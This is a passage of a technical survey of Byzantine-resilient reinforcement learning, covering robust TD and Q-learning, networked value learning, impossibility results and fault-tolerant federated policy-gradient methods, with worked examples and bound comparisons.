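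Their version, RUMEM, first keeps only every τ-th sample. The spacing τ is the time it takes for the trajectory's state to become nearly independent of its earlier state, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. The proof then uses a *coupling*, which constructs a second sequence of independent samples that is identical to the spaced-out one except with very small probability. Whenever the two sequences match, the guarantee for independent samples applies to the trajectory. The number of clean buckets is random, so the proof also has to cover every number that could plausibly occur.

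The two-state environment has a forgetting time of two steps under the paper's definition. With a million rewards, ε = 0.001 and a failure probability of 1%, the theorem's formulas mean keeping one reward in 59, or about 17,000, and dividing them into roughly 1,900 buckets of nine. About 17 of the kept rewards are false, so they can corrupt at most about 17 buckets.

After N samples, the error of the robust average is of order √ε + √(τ/N), up to a logarithmic factor. The theorem requires N to be at least 4τ times the number of buckets, which must itself be at least 12εN/τ. Together, these conditions limit ε to about 1/48, so the proof covers only about 2% corrupted rewards, although the threat model allows any fraction below half. The learner must also know ε and the forgetting time in advance.

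### The price of corrupted rewards

After T steps, Robust-TD's expected squared error is at most of order

τ̄Γ/T + εΓ, with Γ = K/(ω²(1 − γ)²)

up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the size and variance of the true rewards and on the starting point. Here τ̄ is the forgetting time and K is the number of features. The part that shrinks with T agrees with the known rate for TD(0) without attackers. The O(ε) part remains however long the learner trains, but unlike the error of ordinary TD(0), it does not depend on how large the false rewards are. In simulations with the same kind of attack, the error settled close to zero.

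No method can avoid this kind of error in general. Maity and Mitra proved this with two single-state environments. Suppose ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. In one environment, the true reward is 10 with probability about 0.25% and otherwise 0. In the other, it is −10 with the same probability and otherwise 0. The adversary adds false rewards of 10 and −10 so that, in both environments, the learner sees each value 0.5% of the time and 0 otherwise.

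The learner cannot tell the environments apart, however much data it collects. Their average rewards are close, about 0.025 and −0.025, but their values are about 2.5 and −2.5. Any estimate is therefore off by at least 2.5 in one of them. In general, the unavoidable error is of order r√ε/(1 − γ), where r is the standard deviation of the true rewards. The square of this error depends on ε, r and γ in the same way as the upper bound. The argument relies on rare but large true rewards, which the upper bound permits because it requires only a finite variance. The factor 1/ω² has no matching lower bound, so rarely visited states may do less harm than the theorem allows.

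### Freezing the target for Byzantine agents

Two later papers use robust averaging when agents learn together through a server and some of them are Byzantine. In *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication*, Maity and Mitra (2026) divide training into epochs. At the start of each epoch, the server sends its current Q-estimates to every agent. Each agent keeps these estimates fixed while it collects data, then sends back its average target for every state-action pair. The server combines the averages with median-of-means and updates its estimates once.

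During an epoch the target therefore stands still, and the server faces an ordinary robust estimation problem. Each message also covers all states, which avoids the problem of messages that are almost entirely zero. Contraction then links the epochs. With M agents, T samples per state and action at each agent, and a Byzantine share of ε, the final error is of order

1/((1 − γ)^2.5 · √(MT)) + √ε/((1 − γ)^2.5 · √T)

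up to logarithmic factors. At γ = 0.99, the power of 1/(1 − γ) is 100,000. One factor of 100 comes from the range of the targets and another from the recursion. The remaining factor of 10 arises because a larger γ requires more epochs, which leaves less data for each.

This error disappears as T grows because the honest averages converge to the same number, as in Yin and colleagues' supervised bound for i.i.d. data. Robust-TD's error does not, because the false rewards are part of the learner's only data stream, and more data bring more of them.

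This theorem assumes that agents can draw independent samples for every state and action at will. It also requires

16ε + (512/(7M)) · log(2|S||A|T/δ) + 2/M < 1

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The Byzantine share must therefore be below 1/16, which excludes 4 agents out of 20. For the paper's own simulation, with ten states, five actions and 25,000 samples, the condition would require about 1,300 agents even without attackers. The simulation used at most 1,000, with 10% of them Byzantine, and the error still fell as the number of agents grew.

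Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, extend the approach to agents that each follow a single trajectory. The server uses a trimmed mean, and for i.i.d. samples the error is of order

1/√(λNT) + ε/√(λT)

up to logarithmic factors and powers of 1/(1 − γ), where N is now the number of agents and λ is the frequency of the least visited pair of state and action. A lower bound shows that the ε/√T term is unavoidable. A coupling argument carries the result over to trajectories.

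They write that, to their knowledge, no earlier work on robust distributed learning had dealt with time-correlated trajectories. This claim seems too strong, since Wu and colleagues analysed Byzantine-resilient TD learning on a connected trajectory in 2020.

### When the policy changes the data

In all these TD and Q-learning results, the agents collect data with fixed policies. The target moves because the estimates change, but the transition probabilities, the share of time spent in each state and the correct answer stay the same. In Q-learning, the best action according to the estimates may change, but the policy that collects the data does not.

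If the agents act on what they learn, the correct answer changes as they learn. Suppose the agent in the two-state environment learns to stay at B with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. The value of B rises from 6.90 to 9.17 and the share of time spent at A falls from 1/3 to 1/11, so estimates that were exactly right under the old policy are now wrong.

Old data then cause errors, because Robust-TD estimates b̄ from the whole history, which is sound only while b̄ is constant. If half of the history comes from the old policy, the estimate for B's part of b̄ is about 0.79 instead of 0.91. Robust-TD's value for B would then be about 7.95, 13% too low, even though every reward is genuine.

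A learner can limit this error by discarding old data or changing its policy slowly, but fewer samples leave more noise for an attacker to exploit. Byzantine agents also gain a new kind of influence, because shifting the shared policy changes which states the honest agents visit and therefore what they report in later rounds. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, have to deal with both effects.

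## Byzantine-resilient value learning over a network

The TD and Q-learning guarantees in the last section either relied on a server or covered a single learner. In a network without a server, agents usually share one environment, but each sees only its own rewards. An honest agent therefore cannot by itself compute the values for the honest agents' average reward, or check its neighbours' claims about their rewards.

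### Byrd-TD(λ), step by step

Byrd-TD(λ), the 2020 method of Wu and colleagues, evaluates a fixed policy with linear features, so the estimated value of state s is φ(s)ᵀθ. Each honest agent i keeps its own copy θᵢ of the parameters. It also keeps an *eligibility trace* z, a fading sum of the features of past states, which lets a surprising reward change the values of the states that led to it. In every step, agent i:

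1. sends θᵢ to its neighbours and receives their parameters;
2. observes the move from state s to state s′ and its own reward rᵢ;
3. updates the trace to z ← γλz + φ(s);
4. computes its local TD increment, gᵢ = (rᵢ + γφ(s′)ᵀθᵢ − φ(s)ᵀθᵢ) · z;
5. drops the q largest and q smallest of the neighbours' values for each parameter, averages the rest with its own value, and adds ηgᵢ, where η is the step size.

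The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly the trace fades. At γ = λ = 0.9, a state visited two steps ago has a weight of 0.81², or about 0.66. At λ = 0, the trace contains only the current state, and the increment is the TD(0) update from the last section. At λ = 1, the method learns from whole sums of observed rewards instead of estimates of the next state's value.

The guarantee rests on these conditions:

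- The policy is fixed, and the states form a Markov chain that can get from any state to any other without being locked into a regular cycle.
- No feature vector is longer than 1.
- For every move, the variance of the honest agents' rewards around their average is at most δ².
- Each agent's q is at least its number of Byzantine neighbours and less than a third of its number of honest neighbours.
- If one removes the Byzantine agents and any q further incoming links of every honest agent, some agent can still reach all the others.

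In the running example with all 20 agents linked to each other, each honest agent has 15 honest neighbours and 4 Byzantine ones, so q = 4 satisfies the fourth condition. With 5 Byzantine agents, q would have to be at least 5, but an honest agent would have only 14 honest neighbours, too few to satisfy the condition. The theorem therefore covers at most 4 Byzantine agents out of 20.

Under these conditions and a suitably shrinking step size, the honest agents' estimates converge to each other. Their mean squared distance from the attack-free TD(λ) solution falls to at most a constant times

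D · δ²/(1 − γλ)²

where D = |H|/m − 1, |H| is the number of honest agents, and m is the smallest number of values that any honest agent averages in Step 5. If all agents are linked and q = b, then m = n − 2b and D = b/(n − 2b). This is also the lowest κ that any aggregation rule can have at a server, and it equals 1/3 in the running example.

The rest of the formula measures how far honest increments can differ. Once the honest agents agree on θ, the increments of agents i and j differ only by (rᵢ − rⱼ)z. The length of the trace z is at most 1 + γλ + (γλ)² + … = 1/(1 − γλ), so the spread of the honest increments is at most δ²/(1 − γλ)². This spread replaces G² in the supervised floor. The value-learning floor has no term for sampling noise because all agents follow the same trajectory and share its noise. If they also receive the same rewards, δ is zero and so is the floor, even though the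 samples are correlated over time.

### Choosing λ under attack

A linear model can rarely represent the true values exactly. Let F* be the smallest approximation error that any θ can achieve. Without attackers, the error of the TD(λ) solution is at most (1 − γλ)/(1 − γ) times F*, so a larger λ gives a better guarantee. But a larger λ also makes the trace longer, which magnifies the differences in rewards that Byzantine agents exploit. At γ = 0.9, the two factors are:

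| λ | Attack factor, 1/(1 − γλ)² | Approximation factor, (1 − γλ)/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 7.3 |
| 0.6 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| 0.9 | 27.7 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 |

Wu and colleagues bound the final error by twice the sum of A/(1 − γλ)² and F* · (1 − γλ)/(1 − γ), where A combines D, δ² and a constant. If A does not itself vary with λ, the sum is smallest when

(1 − γλ)³ = 2A(1 − γ)/F*

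For A = F* and γ = 0.9, this gives λ of about 0.46 and a sum of 8.8F*, compared with 11F* at λ = 0 and 101F* at λ = 1. If A is at least 5F*, λ = 0 is best. It is also best when each state has its own parameter, because F* is then zero. Wu and colleagues similarly recommend a small λ when rewards differ greatly or agents have few neighbours.

The experiments used cooperative navigation, a simulated task in which each agent has to reach its own landmark and loses reward for collisions. The agents followed a random policy, and the task was to estimate its values. In one test, 7 honest and 2 Byzantine agents were all linked to each other, and the Byzantine agents sent their true parameters with the sign reversed. Plain averaging failed, while Byrd-TD(λ) remained robust at λ = 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. It was also robust in random networks of nine agents. Other tests used Byzantine agents that sent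 only zeros or added random noise to an honest agent's parameters.

The test with 9 linked agents falls just outside the theorem's conditions. Each honest agent had 6 honest neighbours, which requires q to be below 2, but the experiment used q = 2. The step size also shrank like 1/√k, where k is the number of steps, while the theorem for the floor uses 1/k. Trimming therefore seems to work somewhat beyond its proven range, at least against simple attacks.

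### Why exact values are out of reach

Better algorithms may lower the error floor, but none can remove it in general. Lee and Panagou write in their 2026 actor-critic paper that learning optimal policies is generally impossible when some agents are Byzantine. They cite *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (Hairi, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which proves a narrower result, that no algorithm can always find the values of a *fixed* policy for the honest agents' average reward. The proof adapts a 2016 argument by Su and Vaidya about optimisation.

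Suppose agent 1 receives a reward of 1 in every step, agent 2 a reward of 2, and so on up to agent 20. One agent is Byzantine but follows the algorithm. The honest agents' average reward is 11 if the Byzantine agent is agent 1 and 10 if it is agent 20. Agents 2 to 19 see the same rewards and messages in both cases, so they must reach the same estimates. At γ = 0.9, the true values are 110 and 100, so the estimates are off by at least 5 in one of the cases, even with more data or more links.

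This example also rules out learning exact optimal values, because every policy earns the same rewards and is therefore optimal. For the same reason, it does not rule out learning an optimal policy, but a small change to the example does. Suppose ten agents receive a reward of 1 whenever the team turns left, and the other ten whenever it turns right. The honest agents should turn right if one of the first ten is Byzantine, and left if one of the other ten is. The messages can again be identical in both cases, so the honest agents cannot always learn an optimal policy. Lee and Panagou's broader claim is therefore true, although the theorem they cite does not prove it.

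Hairi and colleagues then set a weaker goal, which is to learn the values of some weighted average of the honest rewards. They prove that, as with Su and Vaidya's cost functions, no algorithm can guarantee a positive weight to more than |H| − b agents, or 12 of the 16 in the running example. To see why, let agents 1 to 4 receive rewards of 1 to 4, agents 5 to 16 a reward of 5, and agents 17 to 20 rewards of 17 to 20. If the last four are Byzantine, a weighted average of honest rewards is at most 5. If the first four are Byzantine, it is at least 5. The answer has to be the same in both cases, so it must be 5. In the first case, that is the highest honest reward, so agents 1 to 4 must have zero weight.

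Their own algorithm, BDTD, also combines trimming with TD learning. They prove that the honest agents reach agreement, but only for single-feature models and networks in which all agents are linked. The value they agree on may keep changing forever. Hairi and colleagues say that the analysis of Byrd-TD implicitly assumes equal rewards, but this does not fit the 2020 theorem, which allows any finite δ² and includes it in the floor.

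Their experiment shows why agreement is a poor test of success. Ten agents, two of them malicious, learned values for a navigation task. With Krum, the honest agents' estimates stayed close together under all three attacks, but their Bellman error, the gap between estimates and their TD targets, was large, so they had agreed on bad values. BDTD did best overall, although its theorem does not cover this experiment, which used 40 features.

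### Q-learning with trimmed estimates

To choose actions as well as evaluate them, agents can run QD-learning, a networked form of Q-learning that Kar, Moura and Poor introduced in 2013. Each agent keeps a table of Q-values and tries to minimise the team's average cost, which is equivalent to maximising a reward. After the team takes action a in state s, agent i pays its private cost cᵢ and updates one entry of its table:

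Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) − β · Σⱼ (Qᵢ(s, a) − Qⱼ(s, a)) + α · (cᵢ + γ · min Qᵢ(s′, ·) − Qᵢ(s, a))

The β term moves the agent's estimate towards its neighbours' estimates, and the α term moves it towards the agent's own target. If all agents are honest and every state-action pair keeps recurring, the tables converge to the optimal Q-values for the average cost.

Xie, Mou and Sundaram (2023), in *Communication-Efficient and Resilient Distributed Q-Learning*, show that any algorithm that always finds the exact optimum for all agents when everyone is honest also lets a single adversary dictate the result. Such an algorithm has to give every agent's cost function a weight of 1/n, so an adversary can steer the result by inventing a cost function, just as a single worker can steer a plain average.

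The resilient version is designed to find the optimal values for the honest agents only. Each agent trims its neighbours' Q-values before using them, and the network must meet a robustness condition similar to the one trimming needs in supervised learning. To save bandwidth, each agent sends an estimate only when a test on its own data triggers it. The honest agents' values converge to a neighbourhood of the optimum.

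Trimming makes information flow one way, so Xie, Mou and Sundaram first studied one-way networks without attackers. In these networks, every Q-value ends up within c of its optimum, where c is the largest difference between any two agents' privately optimal Q-values. Each agent can still learn the optimal policy from these approximate Q-values if the optimal Q-values of any two actions in a state differ by at least 2c.

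This condition is demanding because c accumulates cost differences over the whole future. If one agent's costs exceed another's by d at every step, their Q-values differ by 10d at γ = 0.9. If one action costs 1 more than another but leads to the same next state, the two actions' Q-values differ by 1. The guarantee then covers the choice between them only if c is at most 0.5, which limits d to 0.05.

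### Resilient actor-critic methods

Tables are impractical when there are many states. Actor-critic methods replace them with two learned functions, a policy (the *actor*) and a value estimate (the *critic*). In the networked version, each agent also learns a model of the team's average reward, because it cannot observe the others' rewards. It updates the critic and the reward model from its own experience and averages both with its neighbours' versions. It then adjusts its own policy using

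δ = r̄(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r̄ and V are the estimated team reward and value. A positive δ means that the action turned out better than expected, so the agent makes it more likely. Agents do not share their policies, but a false message can still change them through r̄ and V. If an action improves the team's reward but an attacker has pushed r̄ far enough down, honest agents learn to avoid that action.

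Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta showed in 2021 that a single adversarial agent can seriously disrupt this kind of learning. Ye, Figura and colleagues published a defence in 2024 that combines trimming with projection-based updates. As Lee and Panagou describe it, the method needs a (2F + 1)-robust network to tolerate F Byzantine agents and converges only to a neighbourhood of the attack-free result. The size of that neighbourhood is generally hard to determine.

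The proof also requires each Byzantine agent's policy to settle eventually. A Byzantine agent can send false messages, and in a shared environment its actions also affect which states every agent visits. If its policy kept changing, the honest agents would face an environment that kept changing too. Hairi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that Byzantine agents follow the given policy and falsify only their messages.

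### Accepting a value only when enough copies agree

Trimming leaves an error because some false values survive it and some agents end up with too much weight. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, avoid both problems for a different threat, in which all agents are honest and an attacker alters or blocks messages on up to F links in each round of communication. In every step of their method, each agent:

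1. sends its Q-value for the current state and action to its neighbours, labelled with its own number;
2. discards any message it receives that carries its own number or a number that appears more than once;
3. relays the remaining values to its neighbours;
4. collects all the copies it now has of each other agent's value, and accepts a value if at least 3F + 1 copies are identical;
5. applies the QD-learning update with the accepted values in place of its neighbours' values.

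The threshold follows from counting the false copies. In the first round, F attacked links can deceive the agents at both ends, so up to 2F agents may relay a false value. In the second round, the attacker can alter the messages on F more links. An agent therefore receives at most 3F false copies of any value, so 3F + 1 identical copies must be genuine.

True values must also get through, which requires at least 6F + 1 routes between two agents, counting each common neighbour and any direct link as one route. Attacks can spoil 2F routes in the first round and F more in the second, leaving 3F + 1. For F = 1, two agents need seven routes, and four copies must arrive intact.

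The network condition, called (6F + 1, 0)-redundancy, requires any two agents to share either at least 6F + 1 routes or none. The pairs with enough routes must also form a connected network. The all-or-none requirement rules out intermediate cases in which an attacker could make one agent accept the other's value but not the reverse. Because acceptance is mutual, the algorithm behaves like ordinary attacker-free QD-learning on the network of accepted pairs, and its Q-values converge to the exact optimum with probability 1.

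One can build such a network by choosing 6F + 1 hub agents and linking each hub to every other agent. For 20 agents and F = 1, this takes 112 of the 190 possible links. Two agents in a group of 20 can share at most 19 routes, so the method can handle at most 3 attacked links per round in a group of that size. Unlike (2F + 1)-robustness, redundancy is easy to check, taking time at most proportional to n³.

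Lee and Panagou tested the method on ten robots that had to complete six tasks in sequence, each requiring two robots. In each round, an attacker replaced the messages on one random link with values of 10,000. Their method found the best pair for all six tasks, while Q-learning with trimming chose the wrong pair for four. Trimming always removes values as extreme as 10,000, so the wrong choices probably came from discarding honest values. Only the robots in the chosen pair incurred a cost, so at least eight of the ten had a cost of zero, and trimming is likely to discard the few estimates that contain the real cost.

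The actor-critic version applies the same idea to the parameters of the critic and the reward model. Each agent accepts another's parameters if at least r − F copies are identical, where r is greater than 2F. Any two agents must share either at least r routes or at most r − 2F − 1. For r = 5 and F = 1, the threshold is four copies. A pair with five routes still has four good copies after an attack, while a pair with two routes can collect at most three, even if the attacker adds one. Both agents in a pair therefore always make the same decision.

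This version can work with as few as three routes for F = 1, compared with seven for Q-learning, partly because its attacker is weaker. The limit of F attacked links applies to both rounds together, and the proof counts only one false copy per attacked link. With linear features, the critic and reward model converge to their attack-free limits for any fixed policy. When the policies also learn, they settle at a stable point of the attack-free learning process. "Exact" here means undisturbed by the attack, not optimal, since an actor-critic method may settle on a suboptimal policy even without attackers.

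In a simulation, ten agents learned to form a circle around a landmark while an attacker altered messages on one or two links. Agents trained with the new method earned as much reward as agents trained without an attack. Those trained with trimming alone, or with the method of Ye, Figura and colleagues, settled at lower rewards. The agents used small neural networks, which the theorem does not cover. The comparison favours the new method, because the other two were designed for Byzantine agents rather than attacked links.

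### Exact limits for a weaker attacker

The exact results do not contradict the impossibility theorem, because Lee and Panagou assume that every agent is honest. Matching copies show that an agent sent a value, but not that the value is true. If a Byzantine agent invents a reward and sends every neighbour the same false estimate, all the relayed copies agree and the honest agents accept the estimate. The method then gives the invented reward the same weight as an honest one. In the table, "agents" means that Byzantine agents may send any message.

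| Method | What may be corrupted | Rewards may differ | Value estimates | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrd-TD(λ) | Agents | Yes, up to δ² | Linear | Near the TD solution, exact if rewards are equal |
| BDTD | Agents | Yes | Linear, one feature | Agreement only |
| Trimmed Q-learning (Xie, Mou and Sundaram) | Agents | Yes | Table | Near the honest agents' optimum |
| Projection actor-critic (Ye, Figura and colleagues) | Agents whose policies settle down | Yes | Linear | Near the attack-free result |
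| Two-hop Q-learning | Up to F links per round | Yes | Table | Exact optimum |
| Two-hop actor-critic | Up to F links per step | Yes | Linear | Exact attack-free limit points |

When only links are at risk, digital signatures are a simpler defence than relaying, because a receiver can detect an altered message from its signature without other copies. Relaying is still useful if agents cannot sign messages, or if the attacker blocks messages instead of altering them, since a blocked link could otherwise make the exchange one-sided. But relaying takes a lot of bandwidth. If 20 agents are all linked to each other, each sends 19 values in the first round and up to 361 in the second. In the actor-critic version, each value is a full set of critic and reward-model parameters.

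## Byzantine-resilient policy gradients

The guarantees for supervised learning don't carry over to TD learning and Q-learning because their updates are generally not the gradient of any fixed loss. Policy-gradient methods have a fixed objective because they adjust the policy directly to raise the expected reward. In their simplest form, they learn from complete trajectories without value estimates, so they avoid targets that shift with the learner's estimates.

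### The gradient of the expected reward

A trajectory τ is one episode of states and actions, and R(τ) is its discounted reward. For a policy π with parameters θ, the objective is J(θ) = E[R(τ)]. Its gradient is

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₕ ∇log π(aₕ | sₕ; θ) ]

The formula comes from applying the identity ∇p = p∇log p to the probability of a trajectory. That probability is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the transition terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on θ. An agent can therefore estimate the gradient without knowing the transition probabilities.

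Suppose an episode is a single decision, in which turning left earns 1 and turning right earns 0. The policy turns left with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so J = p and the true gradient is p(1 − p), or 0.25 at p = 0.5. The formula then gives an estimate of 1 − p = 0.5 for a left turn and 0 for a right turn. Both turns are equally likely, so the estimates average 0.25.

### Why the supervised proof carries over

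The three-step derivation of the error floor requires a fixed smooth objective, honest messages that equal its gradient on average, and a limit on how much those messages differ.

The expected return J is a fixed function of the policy parameters θ, even though the data change with the policy, because J averages over the trajectories that each policy produces. J is smooth if the first and second derivatives of log π are bounded. The smoothness constant L can grow with the square of the episode length, so training may require very small steps when episodes are long.

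The policy gradient estimate is unbiased if the trajectories come from the current policy. States within an episode depend on each other, but the method treats the whole episode as one sample, and separate episodes are independent. This avoids the correlated samples that complicate TD learning.

If all agents act in identical copies of the environment, their expected gradients are equal and G is zero. Messages from honest agents then differ only by sampling noise, whose variance is at most σ²/N when each agent averages N trajectories.

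Inserting this into the derivation, with step size 1/L, gives a floor for the expected squared gradient of

(2κ + 2/|H|) · σ²/N

The first part is the aggregation error and the second is the sampling error of the honest average. With 20 agents, 4 of them Byzantine, the trimmed mean has a floor of 5.5σ²/N, which larger batches make as small as desired.

Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021) write in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* that supervised Byzantine-resilient methods cannot be applied directly to reinforcement learning, because the policy changes the distribution of trajectories, the objective is not concave, and gradient estimates are very noisy. But neural networks in supervised learning also have non-convex losses and noisy gradients, and the theory of Byzantine-resilient supervised learning covers both. The changing distribution is new, but it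 causes no bias as long as agents collect fresh trajectories for every update. It becomes a problem only when a method reuses old data or compares two policies on the same data, as faster methods do.

### FedPG-BR

The method of Fan and colleagues, FedPG-BR, combines a filter with variance reduction. In each round:

1. Every honest agent samples N trajectories from the current policy and sends the average gradient.
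2. The server finds the messages that lie within a threshold distance of more than half of all messages. Among these, it chooses the one nearest to their mean as a reference.
3. It averages all messages within the threshold of the reference. If fewer messages pass than there should be honest agents, it repeats the filtering with a wider threshold of 2σ.
4. It takes several small steps. Before each one, it samples a few trajectories itself and uses them to correct the average for the policy's change since the round began.

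The correction in Step 4 needs gradients at both the old and the new policy, but the server's trajectories come only from the new one. The server therefore multiplies each old-policy gradient by an importance weight, the probability of the trajectory under the old policy divided by its probability under the new one. This makes the estimate unbiased, but the weights can vary widely over long episodes. For example, if the old policy turns left with probability 0.5 at every step, the variance of the weight over 100 steps rises from 0.04 to about 58 when the new policy's probability of turning left goes from 0.51 to 0.6.

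The theorem assumes that one bound on this variance holds for all pairs of policies. It also assumes that every trajectory's gradient lies within σ of the true gradient, which is stricter than a bound on the variance. The server must be honest and have its own copy of the environment, and fewer than half of the agents must be Byzantine.

With n agents and a Byzantine share of α, the part of the error bound that remains after many rounds is

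8σ²/((1 − α)²nN) + 96α²σ²V/((1 − α)²N)

where V = 2 log(2n/δ) and δ is the filter's permitted failure probability. For 20 agents with 4 Byzantine and N = 100, the largest δ the theorem allows is 1/10,000. The bound is then about 1.55σ², almost all of it from the second term. The simple derivation with the trimmed mean gives 0.055σ² for the same batch, 28 times less. FedPG-BR's bound would be smaller only if Byzantine agents were very rare, because it grows with α², while the trimmed mean's κ grows roughly with α. What the specialised method gains is speed. To make the gradient ten times shorter, ordinary policy gradient needs 10,000 times as many trajectories and FedPG-BR about 2,150 times as many.

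Fan and colleagues tested FedPG-BR with 10 agents, 3 of them Byzantine, on balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and controlling a simulated running robot. The Byzantine agents sent random vectors, acted at random, or reversed their gradients and multiplied them by 2.5. On the running task, FedPG-BR performed about as well as it did with 10 honest agents. Two methods that averaged all messages did worse than an agent learning alone, and did not learn at all when the Byzantine agents acted at random.

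### Weaker noise assumptions and no server

*Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (Jordan, Fan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the strict bound on every trajectory's gradient with the usual bound on the gradient's variance. Its server-based method, ByzPG, adapts Byz-VR-MARINA, a supervised learning method that combines occasional large batches with corrections that take little computation. ByzPG can use robust aggregation rules from supervised learning and tolerates any minority of Byzantine agents.

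The main change is who collects the data. With N = 100, in about one round in 100, each agent collects 100 trajectories and the server combines the agents' gradients with a robust rule. In the other rounds, only the server samples, using a small batch and importance weights. Jordan and colleagues found in their analysis that the bias from filtering small batches outweighs the benefit of more data. The server must therefore be able to act in the environment itself, as in FedPG-BR. A company that only coordinates hospitals, for example, could not do this.

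The second method, DecByzPG, has no server. Every agent aggregates the gradients it receives, updates its policy, and exchanges parameters with all the others in several rounds of *averaging agreement*. Each round at least halves the largest disagreement among a large set of honest agents, so ten rounds reduce it about a thousandfold. With 20 agents, ten rounds require 3,800 messages per training step, each containing all of the policy's parameters. Fewer than a quarter of the agents may be Byzantine, so a group of 20 can have at most 4. In large groups, the guarantee may not cover a small share of the honest agents.

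Jordan and colleagues tested DecByzPG with 13 agents, 3 of them Byzantine, which is the most the theorem allows. On pole balancing and spacecraft landing, it did nearly as well under three attacks as plain averaging did without one. Byzantine agents that took random actions barely affected plain averaging on the pole task, so that attack is a weak test of a defence there. In the more revealing attacks, they sent large noise or messages chosen to bring the average close to zero.

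### From a small gradient to a good policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy can have a small gradient and still perform badly. In the one-decision example, a policy that turns left with probability 0.001 has a gradient of about 0.001, so it would count as nearly converged under the theorems above, yet it earns on average only 0.001 out of a possible 1.

*Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries* (Ganesh, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bounds how far the learned policy's reward can fall short of the best possible. Its method, Res-NHARPG, combines momentum with second derivatives of the objective, which it uses to estimate how the gradient changes between updates, so it needs neither importance weights nor trajectories collected by the server. The server combines the agents' messages with a robust rule and takes a step of preset length in the resulting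 direction.

The stronger result requires the stronger assumption that moving the parameters in any direction changes the policy's action probabilities by at least a fixed amount, as measured by the Fisher information. In the example, this information is p(1 − p), which approaches zero as the policy becomes deterministic. The theorem therefore excludes the nearly deterministic policies for which a small gradient was misleading. Ganesh and colleagues cite work showing that the assumption holds for some policies with normally distributed actions. A further error remains if the policy class is too limited to represent good behaviour.

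The bounds compare as follows, up to constants and, in the last row, a logarithm of 1/ε:

| Method | Server | Byzantine share | Meaning of ε | Trajectories per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedPG-BR | Trusted, collects data | Below 1/2 | Length of the gradient | (n^(−2/3) + α^(4/3))/ε^(10/3) |
| ByzPG | Trusted, collects data | Below 1/2 | Length of the gradient | (√(α/n) + 1/n)/ε³ |
| DecByzPG | None | Below 1/4 | Length of the gradient | (α^(3/2) + √α/n)/ε⁴ + (√(α/n) + 1/n)/ε³ |
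| Res-NHARPG | Trusted, only aggregates | Below 1/2 | Shortfall in reward | (1/n + λ² log n)/ε² |

When α is 0.2, the factor in FedPG-BR's row is 0.25 for 20 agents and cannot fall below 0.12, however many agents join. ByzPG's factor is 0.15 for 20 agents and keeps falling as more join.

In the last row, λ bounds a rule's error as a multiple of the largest distance between two honest messages. Ganesh and colleagues call their result optimal, up to logarithms, for the trimmed mean and for minimum-diameter averaging, which averages the most compact subset of n − b messages. For the trimmed mean, this claim depends on treating the number of parameters as a constant. For a large neural network, the λ they use becomes 2b/√(n − b), which is 2 in the running example. The factor in the table is then about 12, compared with 1 for a single agent, so the bound does not show that cooperating helps. The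 newer constant κ implies a smaller λ, but the factor is still about 4. Minimum-diameter averaging lowers the factor to 0.8, but finding the most compact subset is impractical for large groups. The optimality claim also relies on a lower bound from supervised learning, which Ganesh and colleagues say they believe applies to reinforcement learning but do not prove.

The experimental results look better than these numbers. With 10 agents, 3 of them adversarial, all six robust rules reached the maximum score of 500 on pole balancing within 1,000 trajectories. On a harder pendulum task, some of the rules fell short of expert level, but minimum-diameter averaging reached it under every attack.

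### When agents have different amounts of data

These methods give equal weight to agents that collect equally many trajectories. If agents instead report averages for individual states, their sample sizes can differ enormously, because one agent may often visit a room that another has seen once. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, designed an estimator called COW for this case:

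1. The server draws a confidence interval around each agent's reported average. The more samples the agent claims, the narrower the interval.
2. It finds the largest group of agents whose intervals all share a common point.
3. It reduces every claimed sample size above the (2b + 1)-th largest to that size.
4. It averages the group's reports, weighted by the capped sample sizes.

Suppose that 100 agents, one of them Byzantine, report averages of data with a standard deviation of 1. Two honest agents and the Byzantine one claim 10,000 samples each, and the other 97 have one sample each. The trimmed mean treats all reports alike, so its error is typically about 0.1. COW gives almost all the weight to the three large reports. At a failure probability of 1%, their intervals extend 0.044 to either side, so the Byzantine average can differ from the honest ones by at most about 0.09. Because it has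 a third of the weight, it can shift the result by about 0.03. Claiming more samples would not help the attacker, because the server would cap the claim at 10,000.

The cap also discards information. With 4 Byzantine agents out of 20, the accuracy depends on the ninth-largest sample size, even if a few honest agents have unlimited data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues prove that no estimator can avoid this dependence in general.

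They use COW in value iteration, a method that computes values backwards from the end of an episode, rather than in policy gradients. In their online algorithm, all honest agents follow the same exploratory policy, which keeps their sample sizes similar. The total regret over K episodes is of order

(1 + α√n) · H²S√(AnK)

up to logarithms, for S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. In the running example, the factor that contains α is 1.9, so Byzantine agents less than double the bound. The regret per episode still goes to zero, because honest agents share one environment and their averages become more precise over time.

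When agents can only submit old data, the server cannot even out the samples, so COW can estimate the value of a state-action pair only if at least 9 of the 20 agents have data on it. If a good policy often visits states that too few agents cover, more data on other states does not remove the error. Both results require a tabular setting, and the paper has no experiments.

### When environments differ

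FedPG-BR, ByzPG, DecByzPG and Res-NHARPG all assume identical environments. If environments differ, the floor κG² applies again, as does the argument about two possible honest groups. No method can then always learn the best policy for the honest agents' average reward, as with the networked agents in the last section.

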